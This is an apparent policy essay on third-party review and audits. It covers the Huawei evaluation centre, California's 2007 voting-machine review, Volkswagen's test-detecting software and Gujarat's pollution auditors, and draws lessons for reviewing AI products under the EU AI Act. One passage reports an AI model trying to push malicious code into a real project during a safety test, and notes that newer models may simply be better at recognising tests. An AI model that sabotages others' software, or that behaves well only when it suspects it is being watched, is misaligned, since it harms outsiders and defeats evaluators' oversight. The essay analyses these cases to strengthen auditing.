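The Board recorded in both its 2019 and 2020 reports that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The NCSC blamed poor engineering, which attackers from any country might exploit.

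Huawei (2019) overstated the findings of the Board's 2019 report. Its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the report confirmed that Huawei's equipment had no "backdoors", meaning hidden ways in. The Board had not said this, and could hardly have done so when the centre could not link most of the deployed software to the code it had read. Reviewers also cannot predict from code what a company will do under government pressure. As IT World Canada pointed out, the Board did not address the claim that a Chinese security law could force Huawei to help the country's intelligence agencies.

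The poor reports did not lead directly to Huawei's removal either. In January 2020, after two reports giving only limited assurance, the government still let operators use Huawei's equipment under conditions, one of which was that the centre continued its work. In May the United States tightened its sanctions, making it harder for Huawei to obtain parts made with American technology. The NCSC feared that it and the centre would then be unable to provide sufficient assurance about some products. The centre had already begun to examine equipment that Huawei had redesigned to avoid American parts, and expected it to need considerably more work.

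In July the government barred operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year. They could keep using their existing equipment for seven years, according to TechRadar's *UK experts criticise Huawei progress on addressing security issues*. The Board had no input into either decision. Review still affected the outcome, since the government said it changed its policy because officials expected to be less able to review future products.

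### Knowledge without confidence

The NCSC saw the discovery of so many faults as a sign that the arrangement was "working properly". It had designed the wider strategy for managing Huawei, so it was partly judging its own work. It would presumably have taken a clean result as a good sign too, so the claim is hard to test.

The centre did give Britain knowledge it could not easily have obtained otherwise. Operators learned which equipment was weak and could plan around it. In 2019 the centre found at least one vulnerability so serious that it delayed giving Huawei the full details until British officials and operators had time to respond. The NCSC also knew the equipment well enough to tell Huawei how to fix it, and did so in one case that year. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited that year's vulnerabilities in Britain.

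Access did not lead to the trust that some had hoped for. About 40 vetted specialists worked for years with far more access than any AI company has given METR, and they could not establish that Huawei's products would be safe to maintain in the long run. Their inability to do so was a finding about Huawei rather than a failure of the review. With only finished equipment, the centre could still have found many individual vulnerabilities, but it would have struggled to discover why they kept returning.

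Openness also put Huawei at a disadvantage. The centre did not examine rival manufacturers' equipment, so its reports cannot show whether the rivals' code was any better. Letting reviewers in may therefore make a company look worse than competitors that refuse review.

The public has since stopped receiving reports on the centre's work. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeats a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided to withhold the annual report after 2021. A minister could apparently stop the Board from publishing, even though Huawei could not. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* adds that the centre was still operating, but that it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports.

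### Code and weights

Much of an AI product is ordinary software, and the British experience applies directly to that part. Larkfield can easily prove build equivalence for its refund tool and safety filter if its normal builds are reproducible. If it has to arrange a special build for each review, as Huawei did, it will probably fall behind on this proof as soon as the product changes.

Checking that the deployed product is the one reviewed is easier for a language model than it was for Huawei's software. A provider copies a file of weights onto its servers without rebuilding it, so a reviewer with suitable access can compare its hash with that of the file they examined. Understanding the file is much harder, because the reviewer cannot read weights as the centre read Huawei's code. Weights contain no forbidden functions to count or misleading names to notice.

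Repairs to an AI model are also harder to check. The centre could examine the new code when Huawei rewrote part of a program, but a developer who trains a model further to remove a fault may change weights throughout it, so reviewers have to test again for problems that were absent before.

Reviewers can still examine how carefully the company works, and should choose their own examples, as the NCSC did in Shanghai. A reviewer at Larkfield could pick one refund from last March and ask which model, system prompt and version of the filter handled it, and which tests that combination had passed. If Larkfield cannot answer, a favourable review of today's assistant is weak evidence about next month's.

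## California's 2007 review of voting machines

The people who reviewed Huawei's equipment could report bad engineering, but they could not stop British operators from buying the equipment. In 2007 Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state, ordered a review of the state's voting machines, and she had the legal power to withdraw approval from any that failed.

### How the machines had won approval

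A voting system had to pass federal testing before its manufacturer could ask California to approve it. Private laboratories known as Independent Testing Authorities did this testing. The manufacturer chose and paid the laboratory, and the laboratory's report stayed confidential, so voters learned little more than that a system had passed.

Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008), who tested machines for California and Ohio, write that testing laboratories mostly checked whether a system worked and whether people could use it, and did no substantial security testing. Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop reviewed some of Diebold's code for California in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (2006), partly because the laboratories had not thoroughly tested the scripts that ran on Diebold's machines.

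Researchers with no official role had to obtain machines themselves. For *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine*, Feldman, Halderman and Felten studied one they had obtained from a private party. They found that an attacker with access to the machine or its memory card for as little as one minute could install malicious code.

A customer could also commission a review, as Alameda County did in 2006 when it hired Pacific Design Engineering to assess its Sequoia system. The firm found that the system sent passwords unencrypted and that the machines used fixed encryption keys. It still called the system "inherently secure", partly because outsiders could not obtain the polling-place machines' operating system and study it for weaknesses. The following summer, Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues studied it for Bowen. They report in *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*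 that the operating system's simple, predictable memory layout made their attack easier to write. Sequoia had not commissioned the 2006 review, but the county already had the machines and had its own reasons to want a favourable result.

### Who reviewed what

Bowen's office hired the University of California, which recruited reviewers from universities and private firms. According to the California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen’s Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007), each system would cost about $262,000 to review, and the vendor would pay half. State law and the certification agreements that many vendors had signed allowed Bowen to demand this.

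The review initially covered eight systems. Vendors held back four that they did not expect any county to use after 2007, and ES&S failed to submit a fifth in time. That left one system each from Diebold (soon renamed Premier Election Solutions), Hart InterCivic and Sequoia.

According to *California voting systems code review now released* (Blaze, 2007), 42 researchers took part in the review. Three teams read source code, and three "red teams" tried to break into the machines and the computers that counted the votes. Three other teams read the manuals, the results of earlier state tests and the federal laboratories' reports. One team assessed whether voters with disabilities and voters who needed other languages could use the machines.

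All the review teams had little time. The team that read Sequoia's code started on 31 May, received the code on 7 June and finished on 20 July. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) estimates that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour. The system had more than 800,000 lines, so reading them all would have taken each of the eight reviewers about 1,000 hours. They concentrated on the design and on the code most likely to affect security.

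The red team for the same system had four weeks. Matt Bishop, who oversaw all three red teams, complained that some documents arrived on 13 July, too late to be of use, and that some helpful software never arrived. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes this complaint in his blog post *More on the California Voting Machine Review* and concludes that the reviewers succeeded only because the machines were so bad. A better system might have passed such a short review and still been insecure.

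The reviewers signed non-disclosure agreements. The Berkeley team worked in a windowless room with an alarm, a safe and computers with no internet connection. It destroyed Sequoia's material when it finished.

### What they found

Bishop (2007), in *Overview of Red Team Reports*, reports that the red teams could compromise all three voting systems in tests that assumed no help from election officials' safeguards. Blaze and colleagues found that none of the Sequoia system's software mechanisms for transmitting results or installing updates could reliably prevent or detect tampering. A poll worker carrying a cartridge of results back to the county office could change the votes on it.

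Sequoia had also written its encryption keys into the software, and they were apparently the same in every machine it sold. Someone with brief access to a machine in another state could therefore extract the keys that protected elections in California. Kerckhoffs's principle requires that keys be easy to replace, but Vigna and colleagues point out that a new key would have meant new software and another round of certification.

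The Diebold reviewers found "serious design flaws" that attackers could use to change the outcome of an election, and the Hart reviewers thought that many of the attacks they described would be extremely hard to detect. Rubin (2007) quotes both reports in *California source code study results* and argues that their findings should end the use of these machines.

Most of the flaws were ordinary programming mistakes. Blaze thought the underlying problem was architectural, because the vote count depended on equipment and memory cards that many people handled, and almost any bug in any of them could matter. He concluded the vendors would have to redesign the systems from the ground up. The red teams could show that an attack worked, but reviewers needed the code and the design to show that repairing the flaws one at a time would not be enough.

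The Santa Barbara team also wrote malicious software that detected the accuracy test officials run before an election, so it could count correctly during the test and wrongly afterwards. Sequoia replied that California already guarded against this by testing machines under election-day conditions.

Blaze and colleagues acknowledge that their report is not a complete list of flaws. Once they had strong evidence that one part of the system was open to tampering, they moved on to another. They also say that they were unlikely to find a deliberately hidden backdoor, and that they could not confirm that the compiled software matched the source code because nobody gave them the tools to compile the code.

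### The decisions of August 2007

Under California law, withdrawing approval of a voting machine affected only elections held at least six months later. The presidential primary was on 5 February 2008, which explains much of the hurry. Bowen announced her decisions shortly before midnight on 3 August 2007. The table is based on Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*.

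| Equipment | Decision | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold and Sequoia electronic voting machines | Approval withdrawn, then restored for limited use | Only for early voting, plus one machine per polling place for disability access; officials must count every ballot cast on them by hand |
| Hart electronic voting machines | Approval withdrawn, then restored | Stricter security and post-election audits |
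| Diebold, Hart and Sequoia scanners for paper ballots | Approval withdrawn, then restored | Stricter security and post-election audits |
| ES&S InkaVote Plus, used only in Los Angeles County | Approval withdrawn | ES&S must put it through a review |

Counties also had to reinstall the software on approved systems, stop using modems and wireless connections, and count more ballots by hand when a result was close.

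Most of the changes were less drastic than the word "decertified" suggests. Bowen withdrew and restored approvals partly to put all the rules for each system in one document. The severe decision was to limit Diebold and Sequoia to one electronic machine per polling place. That limit was easier to adopt in California than it would have been elsewhere, because at least two-thirds of the state's voters had used paper ballots in the previous election. The affected counties still had little time to find other equipment, as the Associated Press reported in *California Restricts Voting Machines* (2007).

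ES&S lost its approval because it was late in supplying the information, equipment and money for a review. Just before the announcement, Schneier had warned that vendors would learn to stall, since refusing to cooperate carried no penalty. Bowen did penalize ES&S, though mildly. The company had submitted everything by then, reviewers reported in October, and Bowen approved the system with conditions on 2 January 2008, in time for the primary.

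The review changed how counties used the machines more than how vendors built them. The California Secretary of State did not end approval for the last of the former Diebold systems until August 2019. Reviewers also could not find out everything a vendor knew. In 2009 Bowen sponsored a bill to make vendors tell the state about previously undisclosed flaws when they discovered them, according to the California Secretary of State.

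### Public reports and confidential annexes

The reviewers split their findings between public and confidential documents. In the public report on Sequoia's code, numbered markers replace file names, function names and line numbers, and a confidential annex lists what the markers refer to. The red team described its attacks in general terms in public and kept the detailed list for a confidential report. Readers of the public reports can therefore learn what was wrong and why it mattered without getting instructions for an attack.

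Florida took a similar approach that summer. SAIT Laboratory (2007) reviewed Diebold software there, published its main findings, and sent technical details of other flaws to the state and the vendor in private appendices. The appendices kept only technical detail from the public, far less than OpenAI could remove under its redaction right.

Keeping the annexes confidential probably gave the machines only modest protection. Blaze and colleagues thought that a sophisticated attacker could repeat their attacks, and perhaps go further, without the source code. Feldman and colleagues had already shown how much a few researchers could do with one machine. No one is known to have used the public reports to tamper with a Californian election, but this is weak evidence, because some of the attacks would have been hard to detect. Hand-counting the paper records offered better protection, because it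 would work even against an attacker who had read the annexes.

The state also published some of the reports only after the hearing on 30 July. Vendors and the public had the red team and accessibility reports before the hearing, but the source code reports came out three days after it. The document reviews were still unpublished on 11 September, when Gideon (2007) asked in *Only Three-Quarters Of the Review Reports Have Been Released* what the state was hiding. The California Secretary of State has since published those reviews.

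### "Not a real-world scenario"

Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) told the hearing that the red team had tested its machines under absurd conditions. It compared the test to a bank robbery in which the front door, guard, tellers and alarm were already gone. Real attackers, it said, would face cameras, locked warehouses, numbered seals and poll workers. Sequoia also argued that the printed record of each vote, combined with audits, would prevent or expose every attack in the report. It added that equipment was only one part of an election, as election officials had long said. It wanted the red team to attack a simulated county whose staff had prepared the machines properly.

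Blaze replied that the red teams had not succeeded by cheating and that the source code showed the security mechanisms they had faced did not work. Sequoia said that nobody could remove a seal without leaving a trace, but Vigna and colleagues report that they easily bypassed seals that Sequoia's own representatives had set up.

Sequoia was right that the review could not show how likely an attack was. Blaze and colleagues acknowledge that the practical danger depended on each county's procedures, which they had not examined. But they add that the locks and seals seemed to be designed for much safer software than the machines had. Simulating a county would have been a useful further test, though it would have covered only one set of procedures in a state with 58 counties.

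Sequoia had argued, among other things, that the paper records would expose an attack and that seals and locked rooms kept attackers out. Bowen's conditions built on these points by requiring officials to count all the paper records and counties to use seals and locked rooms.

The same dispute arose again in Georgia over Dominion machines. MITRE (2023) judged a researcher's proposed attacks infeasible, given the controls it assumed election officials would apply. Princeton CITP published the researchers' argument that their report should be unsealed because attackers could readily find the same problems themselves and election officials needed the information. The researchers also concluded that newer voting equipment was no more secure than older models. Reviewers can reach opposite conclusions about the same machine if one assumes that every safeguard works and another assumes that none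 does, so readers need to know which assumption a reviewer made.

### What a company could offer without a regulator

A company can fairly easily let someone else choose its reviewer. In California, the vendors helped pay for the review, but the university picked the reviewers. For later applications, the state planned to have vendors deposit the cost in a state-controlled account. The state still hires the testers itself. When Los Angeles County applied for approval of a new version of its own voting system, the California Secretary of State asked for quotes and awarded the contract to a testing company, whose *Security and Telecommunications Test Report* (2026) is public. An AI company could similarly pay a university or a customers' association to appoint its reviewer, which should reduce the kind of bias found among India's pollution auditors.

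A company can also promise a public report, if it agrees beforehand on what belongs in the annex. Larkfield's annex could hold the exact messages that got past its safety filter, while the public report gave the error rate and explained its causes. The reviewer would have to decide what went in each, because otherwise Larkfield could move the error rate into the annex.

It is much harder for a company to give a reviewer the power to refuse its product. Larkfield could promise not to release an assistant that its reviewer rejected, but it could also change its mind. A contract would bind it more firmly, but only to the other parties who signed. Bowen's power came from a law that applied to every vendor in the state, including reluctant ones. ES&S missed its deadlines even when the law required it to cooperate, so it would have been unlikely to volunteer.

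## Volkswagen's emissions software and India's pollution auditors

California could demand a voting machine's source code before approving it. Carmakers in the United States must also describe part of a car's design before they can sell it, but the regulator relies on them to do so truthfully, and Volkswagen did not. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who reported on their pollution.

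### What carmakers had to declare

A diesel engine produces soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute the air. Reducing one often increases the other or burns more fuel, so the engine's software has to balance all three. There are sometimes good reasons for the software to relax the pollution controls, for example while the engine is starting or to protect it from damage.

American law calls a part of the design that adjusts the controls in this way an auxiliary emission control device. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016), a research organisation, a carmaker that asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to certify a car must list every such device, justify it and state what it senses. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving is a "defeat device", and is illegal unless one of a few exceptions applies. European law, by the ICCT's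 account, had different rules on exemptions and on penalties for failing to disclose.

Volkswagen left its defeat device off the list, so officials who read its applications had no entry to question. The test results they had were also misleading. In the main American test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory for about 31 minutes, following a speed profile that imitates an 11-mile city trip. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* (2017) that the test is fair and repeatable because the profile is public, but carmakers therefore also know exactly what their software should look for.

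### Three cars on Californian roads

The study that exposed Volkswagen was originally meant to show that diesel cars could be clean. According to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the testing, the ICCT planned to use diesel cars sold in the United States to persuade European lawmakers that low NOx emissions were feasible. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the value of the award for the study at about $69,000.

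Between March and May 2013, the university's researchers drove three diesel cars around California with portable equipment that measured the exhaust (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). The routes covered a range of driving conditions, and one car also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* adds that two of the cars were tested on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator.

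Two of the three cars tested were Volkswagens. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the federal standard allowed and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission or documents.

But the road tests couldn't show why the emissions were so high. A badly adjusted engine might have produced similar figures, and for more than a year Volkswagen admitted nothing worse. It announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, seven months after the university delivered its report. On 3 September 2015, its engineers admitted to CARB that the cars had a defeat device. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the university's study with prompting the official investigation, and says that Volkswagen made the admission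 after both regulators demanded an explanation. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* confirms that the cars met the standards in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving.

### How the software recognised a test

Contag and colleagues later worked out the mechanism from the software in the engine's control unit, a small computer made by the German supplier Bosch. They had copies of the compiled programs, many of them from a Volkswagen website for repair shops, and Bosch technical documents that car enthusiasts traded online. They could not confirm with Bosch that the documents were authentic, but they checked that important parts matched the programs.

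When the engine starts, the software treats the car as possibly under test if a few temperatures and the air pressure are within broad limits. It then tracks the distance travelled and the time elapsed. For each known test, it stores upper and lower limits on the distance a car should have covered at each moment. If the car goes outside a test's limits, the software rules out that test. Once it has ruled out every test, it switches to a second group of engine settings, which allow more pollution.

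This method still works if the software sometimes misclassifies a trip to the shops as a test, because the car then runs cleanly for a while. Misclassifying a test as ordinary driving would have exposed Volkswagen in the laboratory.

One of the settings controls how much exhaust gas the engine recirculates. More recirculation reduces NOx but produces more soot, which clogs a filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general, which alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the company needed it to last 120,000. Bosch's documents call the function that detects tests the "acoustic condition", a name an official could have read in a list of functions without suspecting anything.

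Once the researchers understood the mechanism, they wrote a program to search for it in other versions of the software. The program successfully analysed 924 versions and found the test detector in 406 of them. In 73 of the 406, every stored test profile was disabled, so finding the code did not prove that a car had used it. The search took less than two minutes per version on average, at least a hundred times faster than a laboratory test.

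Four versions of the software for the Passat, apparently released on 3 December 2014, added a check that could rule out a test if the steering wheel turned more than 20 degrees, since nobody needs to steer a car on rollers. CARB was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then. The road tests could not have revealed that someone had improved the detector during the investigation.

Reviewers who have the code still need some idea of what to look for. The search was for stored speed profiles, so it would have missed the simpler device that the same researchers found by hand in the Fiat 500X. In that car, one of the routines for cleaning the NOx filter becomes unavailable after 1,600 seconds (just under 27 minutes), about the length of a standard test.

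Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch wrote both devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat switched them on by choosing particular values. Responsibility for an AI product may be split similarly. Larkfield's provider could build a feature into its model that Larkfield turns on with one line in the system prompt, and a reviewer who saw only one company's documents might not understand what the feature did.

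The Volkswagen case suggests an order for using different kinds of evidence. A company's description of its design is useful, but a dishonest company will leave out whatever matters most. Reviewers can expose the omission without the company's help by testing the product in real use, then use the code to explain the results and determine how far the problem extends.

Regulators drew a similar conclusion. In September 2015, EPA told carmakers that it was adding tests designed to look for defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). Outsiders who cannot read the code can also vary the test conditions and see whether emissions jump suspiciously. ICCT's white paper *Catching defeat devices* sets out this method in seven steps.

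A full declaration would not have settled everything either. The British, French and German governments later tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory. The University of Michigan reports that these carmakers had claimed exemptions for their devices rather than hiding them, so somebody still had to decide whether the exemptions were valid.

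### AI models that recognise a test

Some AI models also recognise tests and note this in their written reasoning. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project. The Institute then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see which would attack outsiders. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of attempts, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 suspected that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of attempts, and Anthropic's newer models suspected this far more often, so the researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at noticing tests. Anthropic and the Institute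 disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the car's test detector on purpose, whereas a model usually learns to recognise tests during training, and its developer may not know. Even an honest company could therefore leave the behaviour out of a description of its design. Reviewers also have no test-detecting function to search for in the weights. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning, but they write that they lacked the information about training needed to explain the behaviour with confidence. A company could at least measure how often its model identifies a task as a possible test and give reviewers that figure with the test results.

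### Auditors whom the factories hired

Volkswagen controlled what its regulator read. Factories in Gujarat had a different advantage, because they chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution.

Gujarat's High Court introduced these audits in 1996 because it thought government inspections were failing. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor may not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board can strike off auditors who file false reports.

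In practice, regulators, auditors and plants told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although the measurements for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some people said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The Board believed the reports were inaccurate and did little with them. Industry then asked the courts to abolish the audits because the Board was not following them up.

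*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment to fix this. Working with the Board, the researchers took all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, chose 233 at random for a reformed system, and left the other 240 under the old one. Staff from independent engineering colleges checked a sample of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The last two rows of the table count readings of particulates (fine solid matter in the air) that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

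| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings |
| Auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
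| Re-checked readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the figure in the re-checks was 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still reported far more readings just under the limit than the re-checks found. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

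### Less pollution, but mostly at the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not they had filed reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and these varied so widely that, for one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

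Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They believe the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

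This pattern fits the Board's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which gave a plant slightly above the limit less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment. In the year before the experiment, the Board had punished about a tenth of the plants by cutting off their water or electricity. Without penalties, honest reports would probably have had much less effect.

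### Why the reform worked as a package

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they had too few plants to test the parts separately and applied all of them to every plant in the reformed group. Some parts would probably have failed alone. If a central pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have kept looking for a lenient one. Random assignment without re-checks would have left auditors free to take bribes. Re-checks alone would have done little to stop auditors from winning business by being known as lenient. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory's bill may invent the readings, no matter who pays the fee.

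Auditors in the reformed group began to receive bonuses for accuracy in the second year, and the pollution they reported immediately rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the trend. This suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers had not randomised them, and something else could have changed at the same time.

### What carries over to AI reviewers

AI companies mostly choose their own reviewers, as voting-machine vendors once chose the laboratories that certified their machines. METR refuses fees, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on companies to invite it back. The Gujarat experiment did not test an arrangement in which companies chose their auditors but did not pay them, so it provides no evidence that refusing fees is enough. Its most useful lesson for AI is that the company under review should not choose, pay or dismiss the reviewer,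 and that someone else should repeat part of the reviewer's work.

Larkfield could arrange this with other retailers. They would pay into a fund run by a consumer association, which would pick each company's reviewer at random from a list and have a second reviewer repeat a fifth of the tests. The association could also check for results clustered just below the agreed limit, the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors. If the limit on wrong decisions were 2% and nearly every review reported between 1.5% and 2%, the association should suspect the reviewers.

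Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs in several relevant ways. Half of the re-checks in the reformed group took place within ten days of the audit, but an AI product may have changed by then, so the company would have to keep a copy of the reviewed version for the second reviewer. The experiment had 42 audit firms available in its first year, while few organisations can review a frontier model, so assigning reviewers at random would change less. It would also be hard to pay reviewers for accuracy when they judge something like whether the risk of catastrophe is "very low". A second reviewer cannot check that by repeating a measurement, as they could with an error rate, and two careful reviewers might disagree about it without either being biased.

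Random assignment also doesn't stop a company from avoiding review. In each year of the experiment, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit report, even though the state could close them for it. AI companies can often decline review without risking any penalty. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic had never skipped the Institute's tests until it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The Institute included the model in the results it published in October, after the release.

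## What laws and public pledges require companies to disclose

Companies that train large AI models have less freedom to withhold information from outsiders than they had two years ago. In the European Union, they must document a model's architecture, and since 2 August 2026 officials have been able to fine them for withholding the documents. In the United States, California requires them to publish safety plans, and Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits.

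### What the EU makes providers write down

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Each provider must keep technical documentation that, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, covers how the model was trained and tested and the results of its evaluation. The documentation must also give the model's architecture and number of parameters (essentially, its weights). Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

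The Act is binding, but it gives little guidance on how much detail is enough. Independent experts therefore drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show compliance. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta is not on the list. Both must still obey the Act, but they have to show compliance in other ways.

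The Code includes a Model Documentation Form, which uses ticks to show who may receive each item. The table lists the items closest to architecture, from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025).

| Item | What the provider writes | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | A general description, about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
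| Design specifications | Main design choices, with reasons and assumptions, about 100 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of weights | A figure or a range | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Training process | Stages, methods and what the model is meant to optimise, about 400 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power used in training | A total | Two significant figures | Nearest power of ten | No |
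| Authenticity | A hash of the model or the web address of the service, where available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run it | About 100 words each | No | No | Yes |

Twenty words is so little that Google's public description of Gemini 2.5 as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer would probably be enough for the first row. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can now also obtain the model's size, which Google withholds from the public. Larkfield would learn only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion weights or "more than a trillion". The description of training would be more useful to a reviewer than the architecture or the size, but Larkfield has no right to it under the Form.

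The Form has no column for the public, but providers must publish a summary of their training content and an address for requests, and the Code encourages them to consider publishing more. The AI Office must request the information in the Form, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for the items it strictly needs. Companies building on the model receive the items meant for them without having to ask. They can also request anything else they need to understand the model's abilities and limits, and a provider that has signed the Code must normally answer within 14 days.

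Signatories also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release. This would help a reviewer find out which model had handled a refund the previous March, if Larkfield had recorded the model's name.

### Test results and outside evaluators

The Act requires documentation of test results, but the Form has no entry for them. Test results matter more under the stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists what providers of these models must add, including their evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, an explanation of how the system's software components fit together. This explanation covers product architecture, but only the part the model provider builds.

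Under the safety chapter of the Code (European Commission, 2025), these companies give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release the model. The Office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company provides an interim report and the Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The company may redact the Office's copy only where national security law requires it. It therefore cannot remove trade secrets from that copy, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic removed them from METR's public reports.

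The report contains only a high-level description of the architecture. However, the company must also give information that shows whether the model changes the overall risk. The Code's examples of such information include a summary of any new architecture that makes models materially more capable or efficient, which is the kind of detail a rival would most want.

The rules on evaluation practices go further, requiring the company to provide every test result relevant to the systemic risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and attach at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test. The Office can ask for more. Random selection makes it harder for the company to show only favorable examples, although the company still draws the sample. Five examples could easily miss a failure that occurs in one run out of 50.

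The company must also describe the conditions that would invalidate its argument that the model is safe. It may have to update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model gains new tools, or if customers begin using it in a materially different way. It normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. Brundage and colleagues wanted audits to lapse when a system's configuration changed. These update rules are the closest equivalent in current regulation, though they apply to the company's report rather than an auditor's.

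Signatories also have to use independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions described in the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. Few organisations can review a frontier model, so the second exemption could become a common excuse, but the company has to justify it to the AI Office.

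If a company uses outside evaluators, it must explain why it chose them and describe the access and resources they had. It can instead have the evaluators send this information directly to the AI Office, which seems better, because an evaluator who had only four days is more likely to point out that this was too short than the company is. The company also passes on any reports the evaluators wrote, while leaving them in control of publication, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The AI Office could therefore receive the company's own report in full and an outside evaluator's report with parts missing.

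The weakness that the Gujarat experiment exposed remains, because the company still picks its evaluator.

### Confidentiality and enforcement

Article 78 of the Act requires officials who receive any of this information, specifically including trade secrets, to keep it confidential and protect it against theft. A company therefore cannot refuse the AI Office on the ground that a design is secret. Confidentiality also means that outsiders cannot tell what the Office has read, how closely it read it or whether it missed something.

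Enforcement began in August. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, says that the Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Act allows the Commission to request access to source code for an evaluation and to appoint independent experts to carry it out, so the company would not choose the reviewer. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Companies can also be fined up to this amount for sending misleading information, so they risk a fine if they leave something out, as Volkswagen did.

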